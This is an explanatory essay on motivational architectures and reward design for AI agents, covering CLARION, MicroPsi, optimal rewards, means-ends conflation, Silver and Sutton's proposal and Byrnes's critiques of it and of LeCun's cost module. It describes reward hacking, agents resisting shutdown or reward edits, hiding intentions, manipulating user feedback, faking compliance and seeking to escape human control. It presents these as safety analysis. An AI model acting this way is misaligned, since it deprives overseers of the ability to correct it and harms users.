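P(explicit) = −0.38x² + 0.20x + 0.58

A weak honor drive makes the agent slightly more careful, and the curve peaks at about 0.61. A strong one makes it rely on automatic responses, and the probability falls to 0.40 when x is 1. The simulated participants scored 0.60 for control in private and 0.52 with an audience, very close to the human figures.

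The model also reproduced the size of people's racial bias when control failed, but Wilson and colleagues had already trained the implicit network on that bias. The match on control is more interesting, but a curve with three constants can easily fit two conditions, so the match means little unless the constants came from other data.

In the air traffic study, people who had to reach a difficult target score landed fewer planes than people who were told to do their best. CLARION agents showed the same pattern. Brooks and colleagues suggest that the target made people think more explicitly about a task they hadn't yet learned. But the researchers set the amount of the agents' explicit processing by hand, at 20% with the target and 5% without, instead of letting the drives determine it.

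Gomez and Sun let a drive determine the amount of explicit control when they simulated an experiment that tested people's memory after a task requiring self-control. Their agents' achievement drive weakened during the first task, which left less explicit control for the second. On one of the memory tests, the simulated group that had exerted more self-control averaged 31.8, and the other group averaged 35.1. The human averages were 32.88 and 34.68. Gomez and Sun report that neither difference was statistically significant, and they didn't attempt a quantitative fit.

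These simulations support the idea that motivation affects how people think, an effect that Psi models with modulators. They provide little evidence for the particular list of drives, since each simulation involves at most one or two of them.

### Needs for a conversational agent

*A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* adapts MicroPsi's approach to agents that act mainly through conversation. The proposed needs are competence, uncertainty reduction, affiliation, affinity, legitimacy, nurturing and aesthetic coherence. Mikeda and Goertzel want the agent to keep each need within a target band instead of maximizing it, so that the agent doesn't become what they call a "pathological caretaker".

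Their formula for urges achieves only half of this. It uses a single target for each need, and the urge rises with the distance below that target. When the agent is far above its target for nurturing, the urge is close to zero, but nothing pushes nurturing back down. Other needs may take over, but an agent with no other pressing needs has no reason to stop fussing over the user.

The agent goes through ten stages for each turn of a conversation. Suppose an obviously distressed student starts a session with a meditation companion. The agent (1) perceives the distress, (2) finds large deficits in nurturing, affinity and competence, and (3) sets its modulators, including arousal, which it sets high. It then (4) summarizes its state as a feeling of concern and (5) interprets the situation as a distressed student opening up. It (6) lists possible actions, such as empathizing, guiding the student's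 breathing or staying silent, (7) scores them and (8) carries out the best one, empathizing and then guiding the breathing. It (9) compares the change in its needs with the change it expected and learns from the difference, and (10) updates its motivational state by a limited amount.

Feelings play a larger role in the LIDA architecture than in the conversational architecture. *Artificial Motivation for Cognitive Software Agents* (McCall, Franklin and colleagues, 2020) bases LIDA's whole motivation system on them, from quick alarms to deliberation and planning. In the conversational architecture, a feeling mostly makes the agent's needs and modulators easier to inspect and helps prepare its decision.

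The score for an action a is

Score(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ × (Πⱼ Cᵢⱼ)^(1/pᵢ) × Πₖ (1 − Dᵢₖ)

For each goal i, with weight wᵢ, the agent takes the geometric mean of the pᵢ considerations C in favour of the action. This penalizes uneven performance. Considerations of 1.0 and 0.1 average 0.55, but their geometric mean is 0.32. The agent then multiplies this mean by 1 − D for each objection D, so an objection of 1 reduces the goal's contribution to zero. Mikeda and Goertzel say that this gives strong objections about safety or legitimacy something like a veto.

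But the veto applies to only one goal at a time. Suppose a companion agent gives nurturing a weight of 0.8 and legitimacy a weight of 0.2, and a user mentions chest pains. Telling the user that it is only anxiety scores 0.9 on nurturing but gets an objection of 1 on legitimacy, because the agent can't know that, so its total is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0 = 0.72. Suggesting a doctor scores 0.5 on nurturing and 0.9 on legitimacy, for a total of 0.40 + 0.18 = 0.58. The agent therefore reassures the user despite the strongest possible objection. To prevent this, the designer has to enter the objection under every goal or remove the action before scoring, as Soar's rejection rules do.

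The agent blends this slow scoring with a fast response to its most pressing need, and relies more on the fast response when urgency and arousal are high. Ambiguity and risks to legitimacy shift the balance back towards slow scoring, so the agent's choice depends heavily on whether it notices the risk in time.

Mikeda and Goertzel describe their work as a synthesis with "partial formalization", not a complete implemented system. They narrate two conversations, one with the distressed student and one with a research assistant, but report no trials with users. They also say that the representation of values and legitimacy needs more work, and that a system could learn to simulate compliance while pursuing something else. As a remedy, they propose keeping a record of the agent's needs and choices that people can inspect. Such a record would show that the agent reassured the user about the chest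 pains because nurturing outweighed legitimacy, which is more than most language models can offer. It would be less useful against an agent that had learned to misreport its needs.

### Who chooses the needs

An artificial agent gets its basic needs from its designer, rather than from evolution as people do. *A Multi-level Model of Motivations and Valuations for Cognitive Agents* (Schaat, Doblhammer and Dietrich, 2014) criticizes MicroPsi because its needs are all hard-wired. The agent can learn new ways to satisfy a need, but it can't acquire a need that the designer left out. CLARION is more flexible because it allows for derived drives, which an agent picks up while satisfying its built-in ones or which people set by giving it instructions.

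Needs could also change as a system develops. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, expects the ethics of artificial minds to change as they mature. He thinks a system that can reflect on and modify itself could reach a higher level of ethics than humans can, if people design and educate it appropriately. This education includes an early focus on goals that benefit people broadly rather than mainly serve particular parties.

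It isn't clear what standard the system would use to revise its needs. It can't use its present needs, for the same reason that Morignot and Hayes-Roth's office robot couldn't judge its own weights. If it uses another standard, somebody has to supply that standard, which raises the specification problem again.

Mikeda and Goertzel's agent has two overarching goals: individuation, which favours stability, and transcendence, which favours growth and openness to revision. At the end of each cycle, the agent moves a fraction α of the way from its current motivational state to a proposed new one. Individuation makes α smaller and transcendence makes it larger.

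This limits the speed of change but not its direction. If α is 0.1 and the proposed state stays the same, the agent will have moved 90% of the way there after 22 cycles, which might be a single long conversation. A related requirement is that similar motivational states remain similar after an update, so that small disturbances don't grow into large changes in behaviour. This helps keep the agent stable but doesn't ensure that its values are good.

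LeCun's proposed architecture avoids these problems by making the basic costs immutable, but this makes any mistakes in them permanent. Revising an agent's needs late in its life may also leave its knowledge organized around the old ones. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* proposes that an agent's core directives shape how it organizes what it learns, so two agents with the same experiences but different directives would organize their knowledge differently.

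### Would users want an agent with human needs?

Psi and CLARION were built to explain humanlike behaviour, so they aren't automatically good designs for an assistant. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), which covers work on putting Psi into an AI system, notes that people will only sometimes want a system to have humanlike emotions, depending on its purpose. The same seems true of needs. CLARION includes a need for dominance because people want power over others, but hardly anybody would want an assistant with that need. CLARION's needs for nurturance and fairness look more promising for an assistant.

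Even the promising needs measure the agent's condition, not the user's. In Mikeda and Goertzel's second example, a user asks a research assistant to summarize the literature on memory consolidation during sleep. The request is vague, so the agent has a large deficit in uncertainty reduction and asks a question before searching. This will often save time, but the agent asks because it is uncertain, even if the user only wanted a rough overview before a meeting and would have been happy with any reasonable summary.

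A need for affiliation could cause more trouble, because it gives a companion a reason to keep the conversation going when the user would be better off going to bed. Nurturing is closer to what a user might want, because it depends on the user's condition. But the agent has to estimate that condition, so a user who hides their distress will satisfy the need as well as one who has recovered.

A person can predict a good deal about a hungry or lonely agent without knowing any of its constants. This gives some support to one argument for humanlike needs, which is that people find it easier to trust an agent whose motives they understand. But people may not want an agent to do what they predict, just as someone who leaves a sandwich in the office fridge can predict that a hungry colleague might eat it without wanting that to happen.

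A better argument for built-in needs is that they can be satisfied. An agent that acts only to restore a need to its set level has a natural stopping point, unlike one that tries to get as much of something as possible. A designer could keep this feature without using the list of human needs, for instance by giving a robot a few needs of its own and treating people's requests as separate missions.

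If an agent has the human list of drives and humanlike weights, a user's request competes with everything else the agent needs. In the example constants from Wilson and colleagues, the achievement drive has a gain of 0.40 and a baseline of 0.10. A request that appeals only to that drive can't raise it above 0.50 when stimulus and deficit are at most 1, while the drive to avoid danger can reach 0.98. That ordering makes sense for a person at work, who should leave a burning building before finishing a report, but it would be wrong for a firefighting robot.

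## Reward functions that differ from what the designer wants

Evolution gave people the needs that Psi and CLARION imitate. It favours animals that leave many descendants, but a hungry animal eats without any interest in descendants. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treat this mismatch as potentially good design. They distinguish the standard by which a designer judges an agent from the reward the agent learns from, then look for the reward that makes the agent do best by that standard.

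### The optimal reward problem

The designer judges an agent by a fitness function F, which scores the agent's whole history. For the cleaning robot, F might count the floors it cleans over its working life and subtract points for every broken vase. The agent learns instead from a reward function r, which assigns a number to each state the agent is in.

Suppose an agent A, with its own particular way of learning, goes into an environment e drawn at random from those it might have to work in. Learning from r, it produces a history h(A, r, e). The optimal reward function is

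r_opt = argmax_r E[F(h(A, r, e))]

where E is the average over environments and argmax_r picks the reward function with the highest average. The best reward is therefore the one whose learner earns the most fitness, whether or not it looks anything like F. It also depends on A, so a reward that is optimal for one learner may be a poor choice for another.

Singh and colleagues expect the optimal reward to capture what is true in all the environments, while the agent's value function captures what is true in its own environment. If water is useful everywhere, thirst can be built into the reward, but each agent has to learn where its water is. The same reasoning applies to exploration and play, which they think probably evolved to be rewarding because they helped animals reproduce. On this view, the monkeys that worked at a puzzle without being given a reward didn't need a deficit to motivate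 them.

### The hungry-thirsty experiment

Singh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated agent in a 36-square grid. Walls with gaps divide the grid into four rooms. One corner has food and another has water. The locations of the food and water vary between environments but stay fixed throughout an agent's lifetime of 75,000 steps.

Eating stops the agent's hunger for one step. Drinking stops its thirst, which then has a 10% chance of returning at each later step. The agent can't eat while it is thirsty. Its fitness goes up by 1 for every step on which it isn't hungry, and drinking doesn't directly increase it.

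The agent learned by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the future reward from each action in each state. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave one number to each combination of hunger and thirst. They judged every reward function at the learning settings that suited it best, so none of them lost merely because of a bad learning rate. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
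|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, thirst lowers the reward from −0.01 to −0.05, even though thirst isn't part of the fitness function.

For comparison, Singh and colleagues tested rewards that, like fitness, depended only on hunger. Many of the other rewards led to higher accumulated fitness than the best hunger-only reward throughout the agent's life, and the differences were statistically significant (p < 10⁻⁵). Every reward that beat the best hunger-only reward penalized thirst, and performance peaked sharply at a penalty of 0.04.

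A likely reason is that the benefit of drinking comes late and unreliably. If the food is ten steps from the water, an agent that has just drunk has only a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of reaching the food before its thirst returns. An agent rewarded only for eating therefore gets little evidence that drinking helps, whereas a thirst penalty makes the benefit of drinking immediate.

The simplest reward, positive for eating and zero for everything else, did very badly. Singh and colleagues suggest this is because it has no negative values. The agent's estimates all start close to zero, so a small negative reward makes the actions it has tried look worse than the ones it hasn't, which leads it to explore.

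Some reward functions also made not being thirsty so rewarding in itself that agents earned little fitness, even though they were free of thirst far more of the time than agents with the best reward function.

### Why a limited agent can need a different reward

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010), Sorg, Singh and Lewis connect this benefit to the agent's limits. They argue that well-chosen internal rewards can improve the performance of computationally bounded agents, which all practical agents are. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* notes that an agent may also be limited by its data or by how it represents the world.

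Suppose a delivery robot plans three steps ahead, as Liu and Schubert's ME did, and the front door is seven steps from where it picks up parcels. The designer wants deliveries, so the robot earns 10 points for each one. Every three-step plan from the pick-up point scores 0, so nothing in the scores favours walking towards the door. If the designer adds 1 point for each step towards the door with a parcel, a plan to walk three steps towards the door scores 3, and the robot keeps going until it delivers.

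A robot that could plan seven steps ahead wouldn't need the extra points. An agent without limits always finds the behaviour that earns the most reward. If the designer can write their objective, F, as a reward, no other reward will lead this agent to higher fitness. The same can be true for a limited agent if its limits don't matter in the task.

Singh and colleagues could look for a better reward for a limited agent by trying every candidate, because there were only four numbers to set. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents a method that adjusts the reward in small steps during the agent's life, using the agent's own experience.

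### Treating means as ends

Giving the robot points for walking towards the door rewards a means to delivery rather than delivery itself. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) show how badly rewarding means can go wrong. They distinguish terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which people want because they lead to something else. In their opening example, Alice's AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. It should cook vegetables more often if she likes them, but look for a healthier ice cream if she dislikes vegetables and wants to be healthy.

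The difference corresponds to the one between reward and value. Let r be the reward that expresses what a person wants for its own sake, and let V be the value of a state, which includes the rewards it leads to. Apart from shifts and changes of scale, which don't affect the ranking of policies, a proxy reward r̂ conflates the two if

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

where β, the degree of conflation, is above 0 and at most 1.

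Marklund and colleagues study an agent that moves among three states. It spends most of its time in a common state worth 0 points. When it tries to leave, it has a small chance ε at each step of reaching the instrumental goal, where it loses 1 point per step. It can then stay there or move to the terminal goal, which earns it M points and returns it to the common state.

Take ε = 1/15 and M = 20, values that the paper uses to illustrate the geometry of the problem. An agent that always moves on needs 17 steps for an average round trip, 15 of them in the common state. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 points per trip, or about 1.12 per step, which is the best possible. With 20% conflation, the numbers are:

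| State | True reward | Value, relative to the common state | Proxy reward (β = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 16.8 | 2.6 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 18.9 | 19.8 |

The instrumental goal has a high value because the terminal goal is one step away. Under the proxy reward, a round trip earns 2.6 + 19.8 = 22.4 points in 17 steps, or about 1.3 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 2.6 per step. An agent that maximizes the proxy therefore stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

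With these numbers, the agent gets stuck once β exceeds about 13%. If the terminal goal is worth 1,000 points and ε is 1/100, a β of just over 1% is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that, in this example, for any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, the agent gets stuck if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

They identify two conditions that make an environment sensitive to conflation:

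- some states offer a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often
- other states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average

The best reward in the hungry-thirsty experiment mostly avoids this problem. It penalizes thirst in itself, but an agent that sat by the water without eating would still lose 0.01 on nearly every step. The agent has to eat to earn any positive reward.

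Conflation can also arise when nobody rewards a means on purpose. Designers often learn a reward function from people's choices, which depend partly on what people expect to happen later, as Alice's may have with the vegetables. Marklund and colleagues show that if people compare single moves this way, a common learning method can learn V instead of r, which is complete conflation.

In one video game, an agent learning from human feedback had to use a ladder on its way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung. In a boat-racing game, an agent rewarded for hitting targets along the course drove in circles, hitting the same ones. Some hypothetical cases are more worrying. An AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder might repeatedly get a patient to resist hand-washing for a minute without curing them, because it earns a reward each time and a cured patient would stop coming. An agent rewarded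 for steps towards being shut down might stay on so that it can keep taking those steps.

The proof covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of conflation to be too strict for real settings. The cases make it plausible that the same thing happens in more complex environments, but they don't show how little conflation is enough to cause serious harm there.

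### When the learner gets stronger

The modified reward that helps the delivery robot can also lead it to stop delivering parcels. Suppose that after each delivery the robot takes 100 steps to go back and wait for another parcel. Each delivery then earns 7 + 10 = 17 points in 107 steps, or about 0.16 per step. Stepping back and forth in the corridor with the parcel earns 1 point every two steps, or 0.5 per step. The robot that plans three steps ahead never discovers that this earns more, but one that works out its best long-run average does.

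| Robot | Rewards for deliveries only | Extra points for steps towards the door |
|---|---|---|
| Plans three steps ahead | Has no reason to approach the door | Delivers every parcel |
| Maximizes its long-run average | Delivers every parcel | Never delivers |

In the optimal reward framework, a reward is optimal only for a given learner in given environments. Even if the extra points work perfectly in thorough tests on the short-sighted robot, there is no guarantee that they will be safe after the designer installs a better planner.

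The designer can easily fix this problem by taking away 1 point for every step the agent takes away from the door while carrying a parcel, so that pacing earns nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell gave a general method in 1999. If Φ(s) is the designer's estimate of how promising state s is, the bonus for moving from s to s′ is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), ignoring any discount on later rewards. The bonuses add up to zero when the agent returns to the state it started from, and staying in one place earns no bonus. In the three-state example, this method would reward the agent for reaching the instrumental goal but not for remaining there.

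The method preserves the ranking of policies under the original reward, so a designer can use it to help a weak learner without misleading a strong one. But the designer must know which part of the reward is the goal and which part is a hint, and a reward learned from people's choices does not separate the two.

### Silver and Sutton's adjustable reward

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed to keep correcting an agent's reward while the agent is working. They predicted that agents would soon learn mostly from their own experience instead of from human data. They write that people typically judge a language model's output before anyone has seen its consequences, and that an agent trained on such judgements can't discover strategies that its judges fail to appreciate.

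They want "grounded" rewards instead, which are signals from the environment, such as exam results, carbon dioxide levels or a user's heart rate. People can also supply these signals, for instance by reporting whether a cake was tasty after eating it.

Silver and Sutton suggest a reward function that selects and combines measured signals according to the user's goal, because no single signal would let users direct the agent towards whatever they want. If the user asks to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The system then adjusts the combination using the user's feedback, such as how satisfied they are. Silver and Sutton call this a bi-level optimization, with user feedback as the top-level goal and the measured signals below it.

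This has the same structure as the optimal reward problem. User feedback takes the place of fitness, and the combination of signals is the reward the agent learns from. Silver and Sutton suggest a similar reading in a footnote. The benefit is also similar, since a fitness tracker can provide a signal every minute, while a user may give feedback once a week.

Suppose an agent's reward is 1 point per 1,000 steps the user takes and 1 point per hour the user sleeps, and the user sprains an ankle. A day with 10,000 steps and 7 hours of sleep scores 17, while a day of rest with 1,000 steps and 9 hours of sleep scores 10, so the agent recommends a walk. The user complains, and the system cuts the weight on steps to a tenth of its original value. Walking now scores 8 and resting scores 9.1, so the agent recommends rest.

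The correction works here because the harm is immediate and obvious, and the agent can't stop the user from complaining. Excessive running that wears out the user's knees over ten years would be harder to correct, because the complaint would come too late.

Asking people about consequences should also reduce the conflation of means with ends. Someone who has eaten a cake can report how much they enjoyed it, while someone judging the recipe has to guess. But this is harder with long-term goals such as learning Spanish. A learner's satisfaction after three weeks depends partly on how much progress they think they are making, so an agent could score well by giving them easy lessons indefinitely. The feedback would then contain the same conflation, and adjusting the reward to fit it would make the problem worse.

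Silver and Sutton acknowledge that learning from experience will increase some safety risks, partly because autonomous agents give people fewer opportunities to intervene. But they think trial and error can often correct a bad reward function. An agent told to make paperclips, for example, could have its reward changed when people showed concern, before it used up the Earth's resources. They add that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

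### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who researches how to align this kind of agent, agrees that powerful AI will probably learn by reinforcement. But in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that the proposed reward would produce an agent that is indifferent to people's welfare and cooperates only while that serves its goals.

He first considers the measured signals. A sufficiently capable agent rewarded for a user's steps could force the user to exercise, or take the tracker and attach it to a paint shaker. An agent rewarded for a Spanish exam result could bribe the examiner. Adding human feedback doesn't remove the problem, because the agent could threaten or manipulate the user into giving good feedback.

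Byrnes interprets the bi-level system as a small learner that sets the weights on, say, 100 signals according to whether the user presses "good" or "bad". He argues that a clever way of choosing the weights doesn't help if every combination leads a powerful agent to do something terrible, and he calls the set of options a "100-dimensional snake pit".

Developers currently train an agent, look at what it does, and change the reward if they don't like it. Byrnes expects this to keep working for a while, and to make a lot of money. But he argues that an agent that plans well enough will treat being switched off or edited as an obstacle to plan around, and may hide its intentions until nobody can stop it. The paperclip example assumes that the agent lets people change its reward, but an agent that wants paperclips has a reason to prevent that.

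This is a strong objection to relying on feedback as a safeguard for very capable agents. A person watching the agent get stuck in the three-state example could correct it, but nobody could correct an agent that way if it controlled its own feedback. Byrnes doesn't prove that every combination of signals would be disastrous. He invites readers to write down a reward function and offers to explain how an agent could exploit it, which puts the burden of proof on the people proposing to build the system. That seems right, given what could go wrong. He also thinks a safe reward function and training environment probably exist, though he says nobody has found them.

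### The replies in the comments

One commenter suggested that developers might have to solve reward hacking before they could build extremely capable agents. An AI researcher rewarded for papers that look good would write convincing papers about ideas that don't work, and progress would stall.

Byrnes replied that developers could avoid this problem with a reward button that they press only once they are sure of the result. If the task is to earn a billion dollars, they can wait until the money is in the bank. This requires an agent that can learn from rare rewards, but he expects developers to build one on the way to human-level AI. The button would work until the agent became able to seize it. He doesn't think the button would work for alignment research, because the agent would learn to produce arguments that convince people, and people can be convinced by bad arguments.

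Another commenter thought that human feedback would fix the problems in Byrnes's examples, since an agent that tried to coerce people early in training would get negative feedback. They worried more about goal misgeneralisation, such as the robot scrubbing the black rug.

Byrnes answered that a capable agent wouldn't be bound by what it learned early on. A chess program learns that losing its queen is usually bad, but it can still discover a winning queen sacrifice. He also expects an agent that keeps learning to correct most of its own misgeneralisation, because acting on a wrong value brings a reward that updates that value. The exceptions are irreversible actions, such as the agent editing its own reward function, and situations that the agent deliberately avoids and so never learns about.

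Another comment defended Silver by arguing that his sketch isn't a full solution, but researchers will be able to improve on it before agents can do irreversible damage. Byrnes responded that nobody knows the problem has a solution until someone finds one. Silver and Sutton's proposal also doesn't settle whether the improvements would come before agents can do such damage. Their only argument about pace is that real-world experiments take time, which may slow an agent's self-improvement. But that would also slow the people trying to learn from their mistakes in designing its reward.

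## LeCun's proposed architecture and its fixed cost module

Silver and Sutton want people to be able to adjust an agent's reward while it works. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher then at New York University and Meta, had earlier proposed an agent whose most basic criteria would never change. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), which presents the design, is a position paper, so it leaves many details open.

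The paper notes that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while a self-driving system may need thousands of trials just to learn to slow down for a turn. LeCun attributes this difference to the world model people already have, which lets them foresee a skid without experiencing one. He wants to build agents that learn such models mostly by watching and that act on built-in objectives instead of external rewards.

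### The modules

The perception module estimates the current state of the world from the agent's sensors. The world model fills in what perception missed and predicts what will happen next, ideally as several plausible futures, because the world is uncertain. The actor proposes actions. A short-term memory stores past, present and predicted states along with their costs. The configurator prepares the other modules for the current task, for instance by adjusting which details perception extracts. It adapts a single world model to each task, so the agent can think through only one complex task at a time.

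The cost module reduces each state to a single number, which measures the agent's discomfort. It has two parts. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired and measures immediate discomfort, such as pain or hunger. The critic is trainable and predicts what the intrinsic cost will be later. For a state s,

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = Σ uᵢ × ICᵢ(s)

TC(s) = Σ vⱼ × TCⱼ(s)

Each ICᵢ is a built-in drive and each TCⱼ is a learned cost. The configurator sets the weights uᵢ and vⱼ.

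The critic learns from the memory. In the simplest version, it looks up the state at some past time τ and the intrinsic cost recorded a little later, at τ + δ. It then adjusts itself to reduce the squared error between its prediction, TC(s at τ), and the recorded cost, IC(s at τ + δ). If a robot has often fallen a few seconds after stepping on a wet floor, its critic will learn to assign a high cost to wet floors. LeCun thinks fear may work in a similar way in animals.

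### Planning as minimizing predicted cost

To plan, the actor proposes a sequence of actions a[0], a[1] and so on. The world model predicts the state after each action, s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]), and the cost module scores every predicted state. The plan's total cost is

F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T])

The actor then changes the plan to make F smaller. Every module is differentiable, so the agent can calculate how a small change in each action would affect F and doesn't have to try plans one at a time. When the agent has a good plan, it carries out the first action or first few, observes the result and plans again. This is the arrangement from the vase example, with the cost added up over time.

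However, adding up the critic's predictions can favor a plan that never completes the task. Suppose the delivery robot's intrinsic cost is −10 at the moment of delivery and 0 otherwise, and its critic looks one step ahead. The critic has learned to give −10 to standing beside the door, because a delivery usually came next. A three-step plan to deliver the parcel and walk away totals −10. A plan to stand beside the door for three steps totals −30, which is lower, so the robot waits instead of delivering the parcel.

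This is the conflation of means and ends that Marklund and colleagues studied. The critic would eventually correct itself, because in its new records standing by the door would lead to more standing by the door. Using the critic only for the last state in a plan would also remove the advantage of waiting. LeCun writes that the total is "generally" a sum over time steps, which allows for this version.

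Planning is slow, so the agent also has a reactive mode, in which a policy maps the current state directly to an action without using the world model or the cost. The agent can train this policy to reproduce actions it first found by planning, much as a driver learns to change gear without thinking.

### The drives and why they are fixed

LeCun suggests many drives for the intrinsic cost. A robot's version of pain could respond to excessive force or to electrical, chemical and thermal hazards, and its version of hunger could respond to a low battery. A legged robot could feel good when standing up. Social drives could make it enjoy human company and praise, feel good when people nearby are happy, and find their pain unpleasant. Curiosity and a drive to have visible effects on the world would give the world model more varied experience to learn from. The cost could also be high when the robot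 wields a dangerous tool.

The list resembles those of Psi and CLARION and serves a similar purpose. LeCun argues that specifying an objective is easier and more robust than programming behaviour directly. A robot programmed to turn left after three metres will walk into a sofa that somebody has moved into its path, but one with a cost for collisions can find another way round.

LeCun gives one reason for making the intrinsic cost immutable, to prevent "behavioral collapse or an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". He doesn't explain the collapse, but if the agent could adjust the intrinsic cost to lower its discomfort, the simplest adjustment would be to make the cost low in every state.

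The intrinsic cost module is immutable, but the configurator can still change the weights on its drives. If it sets the weight on human pain to zero while the robot is in a hurry, the drive is unchanged but has no effect on the plan. The agent needs some flexibility in these weights to concentrate on different subgoals at different times, but this gives whatever controls the configurator partial control over what the agent values. The critic can change too, and LeCun allows it to include costs that the agent has inferred from watching a teacher.

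### Guardrail objectives

A guardrail objective is a fixed cost meant to keep an agent within certain limits, whatever its task. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, a summary of the proposal, lists "violation of hard-coded behavioral constraints" among the discomforts that the intrinsic cost measures. Guardrails are attractive because the agent checks each plan against them before acting, a check that a system trained only on examples of good behaviour lacks.

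But in LeCun's equations a guardrail is one term in a sum rather than a constraint. Like the penalty for the vase, it can be outweighed if the agent has enough to gain or estimates that the harm is unlikely enough. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in agents that use world models, notes more generally that a planner can keep its expected cost within a limit and still permit a few severe violations.

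The guardrail also has no direct effect in reactive mode, because the agent doesn't score its actions before taking them. The cost module still computes the cost of the present state, but only after the robot has reached it. A robot that has practised carrying boxes until it no longer needs to plan could therefore keep carrying one towards a toddler, unless something switches it back to planning.

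### Why hunger, pain and curiosity favour seeking control

Byrnes objected to LeCun's design before making a similar objection to Silver and Sutton. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) agrees that the architecture might lead to AI that people can control and that cares about them. But he argues that it will do so only if somebody works out what code to put in the intrinsic cost module, and that LeCun's few sentences on the subject don't point towards an answer.

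His first premise is that several of the suggested drives give an agent reasons to escape human control. If an agent wants to avoid hunger and realizes that people might decide not to recharge it, it has a reason to make sure it can recharge itself without their permission. If it wants to avoid pain, it has a reason to stop people from being able to hurt it. If it is curious, it has a reason to prevent people from keeping it somewhere dull.

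These are examples of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as resources, survival and protection from having their goals changed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose goal is to fetch coffee. Survival is not a goal for its own sake, but the robot has to keep running to fetch the coffee.

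Built-in needs can have a natural stopping point, as in an agent that acts only to restore its battery to a set level. LeCun's agent doesn't stop at that point, because it tries to minimize its discomfort over the long run. Its battery could run low later, so it has a reason to secure its power supply even when the battery is full.

Byrnes argues that removing the three drives would not be enough. Curiosity may be necessary for the agent to learn at all, and the problem isn't limited to these drives. An agent that really wants to design a better solar cell also has a use for money, laboratories and not being switched off.

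Another reply is that people feel hunger, pain and curiosity and are often good colleagues, so developers should simply treat their AIs well. Byrnes points out that most people also have drives towards kindness and friendship. Sociopaths feel hunger and curiosity too, but treating them kindly doesn't reliably make them kind. They may cooperate only for as long as it is useful to them, and nobody wants a powerful AI to cooperate on those terms.

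This premise holds only for an agent that can predict what people will do and act on the prediction. A vacuum cleaner with a drive to recharge will just look for its dock, but LeCun's proposal is meant as a path to agents that reason and plan much better than that.

### A learned score for kindness

The obvious remedy is to add drives that make the agent care about people, and LeCun's list includes some. Byrnes thinks this would be risky even if it worked, because the agent's selfish and social drives would conflict, and the selfish ones might outweigh the social ones. His second premise is that nobody knows how to write the social drives.

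LeCun doesn't describe how to implement them, so Byrnes proposes a version and invites correction. A robot records video of whatever it is doing. People then rate the frames from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether people nearby are experiencing joy, whether it is in human company, whether someone is praising it, and whether someone is in pain. The combined score adds the first four ratings and subtracts the last. Developers train a neural network to predict this score from any frame, freeze it, and install it in the intrinsic cost module.

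Byrnes then imagines an AI that straps people into beds and keeps them on morphine and heroin drips. The delirious people thank the AI over and over for leaving the drip on. The AI has company, interaction, joy and praise, and nobody is in pain, so the score could be nearly perfect.

The AI wouldn't necessarily set out to do this, just as people generally don't seek out heroin even though it would be intensely rewarding. But Byrnes guesses that some failure of this general kind is fairly likely, and he sees no strong reason to expect otherwise.

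His third premise is that two learned parts have to work in situations unlike the ones they learned from. The score has to generalize from the labelled video to everything the AI later perceives, and the critic from past costs to the costs of plans nobody has tried. An AI that can invent new technology will have many such plans available.

### A planner that searches for errors

Most learned systems occasionally make mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, often with little effect. Byrnes's fourth premise is that these mistakes matter here because the planner searches for plans with unusually low costs, and some plans have low costs only because the score or the critic is wrong about them.

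Suppose the cost module hugely underestimates the cost of one plan in 10,000. If these mistakes are independent and the agent considers 10 plans, there is a 0.1% chance that at least one is underestimated this way. The chance rises to about 9.5% with 1,000 plans and over 99.9% with 100,000. When such a plan is present, the agent picks it because it looks better than all the sound ones. The cost module is equally accurate in all three cases, so a better planner can make the agent's behaviour worse by searching more plans.

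In one of Byrnes's examples, an AI notices that it enjoys films of happy people because they trigger its score for human joy. It starts making its own films and discovers that certain odd textures make them extremely pleasant to watch. The textures have nothing to do with joy, but the network that produces the score responds to them anyway, and the error can't be corrected because the network is frozen. The behavior becomes harmful once the AI realizes that people may want to switch the film off.

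The critic can fail in the same way. If it mistakenly assigns a very low cost to a bizarre plan, the AI would rate that plan highly, even though a person would call it an exploit.

Wang and colleagues describe the same selection effect in existing systems and cite several studies of agents whose planners go beyond the data their world models learned from. In one study, the model's estimates of its own uncertainty were sometimes too unreliable to help. These studies are good evidence that planners can exploit errors, but they provide little evidence about whether the resulting plans would involve deceiving people or seeking power, which depends on Byrnes's first premise.

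The survey also distinguishes two failures that can look identical from outside. The designer may leave a hazard out of the criterion, as with the robot that has no term for vases. Or the criterion may include the hazard, but the agent predicts a state or a cost that makes it look smaller than it is. This would happen if the robot had a term for vases but its world model predicted that the vase would only wobble.

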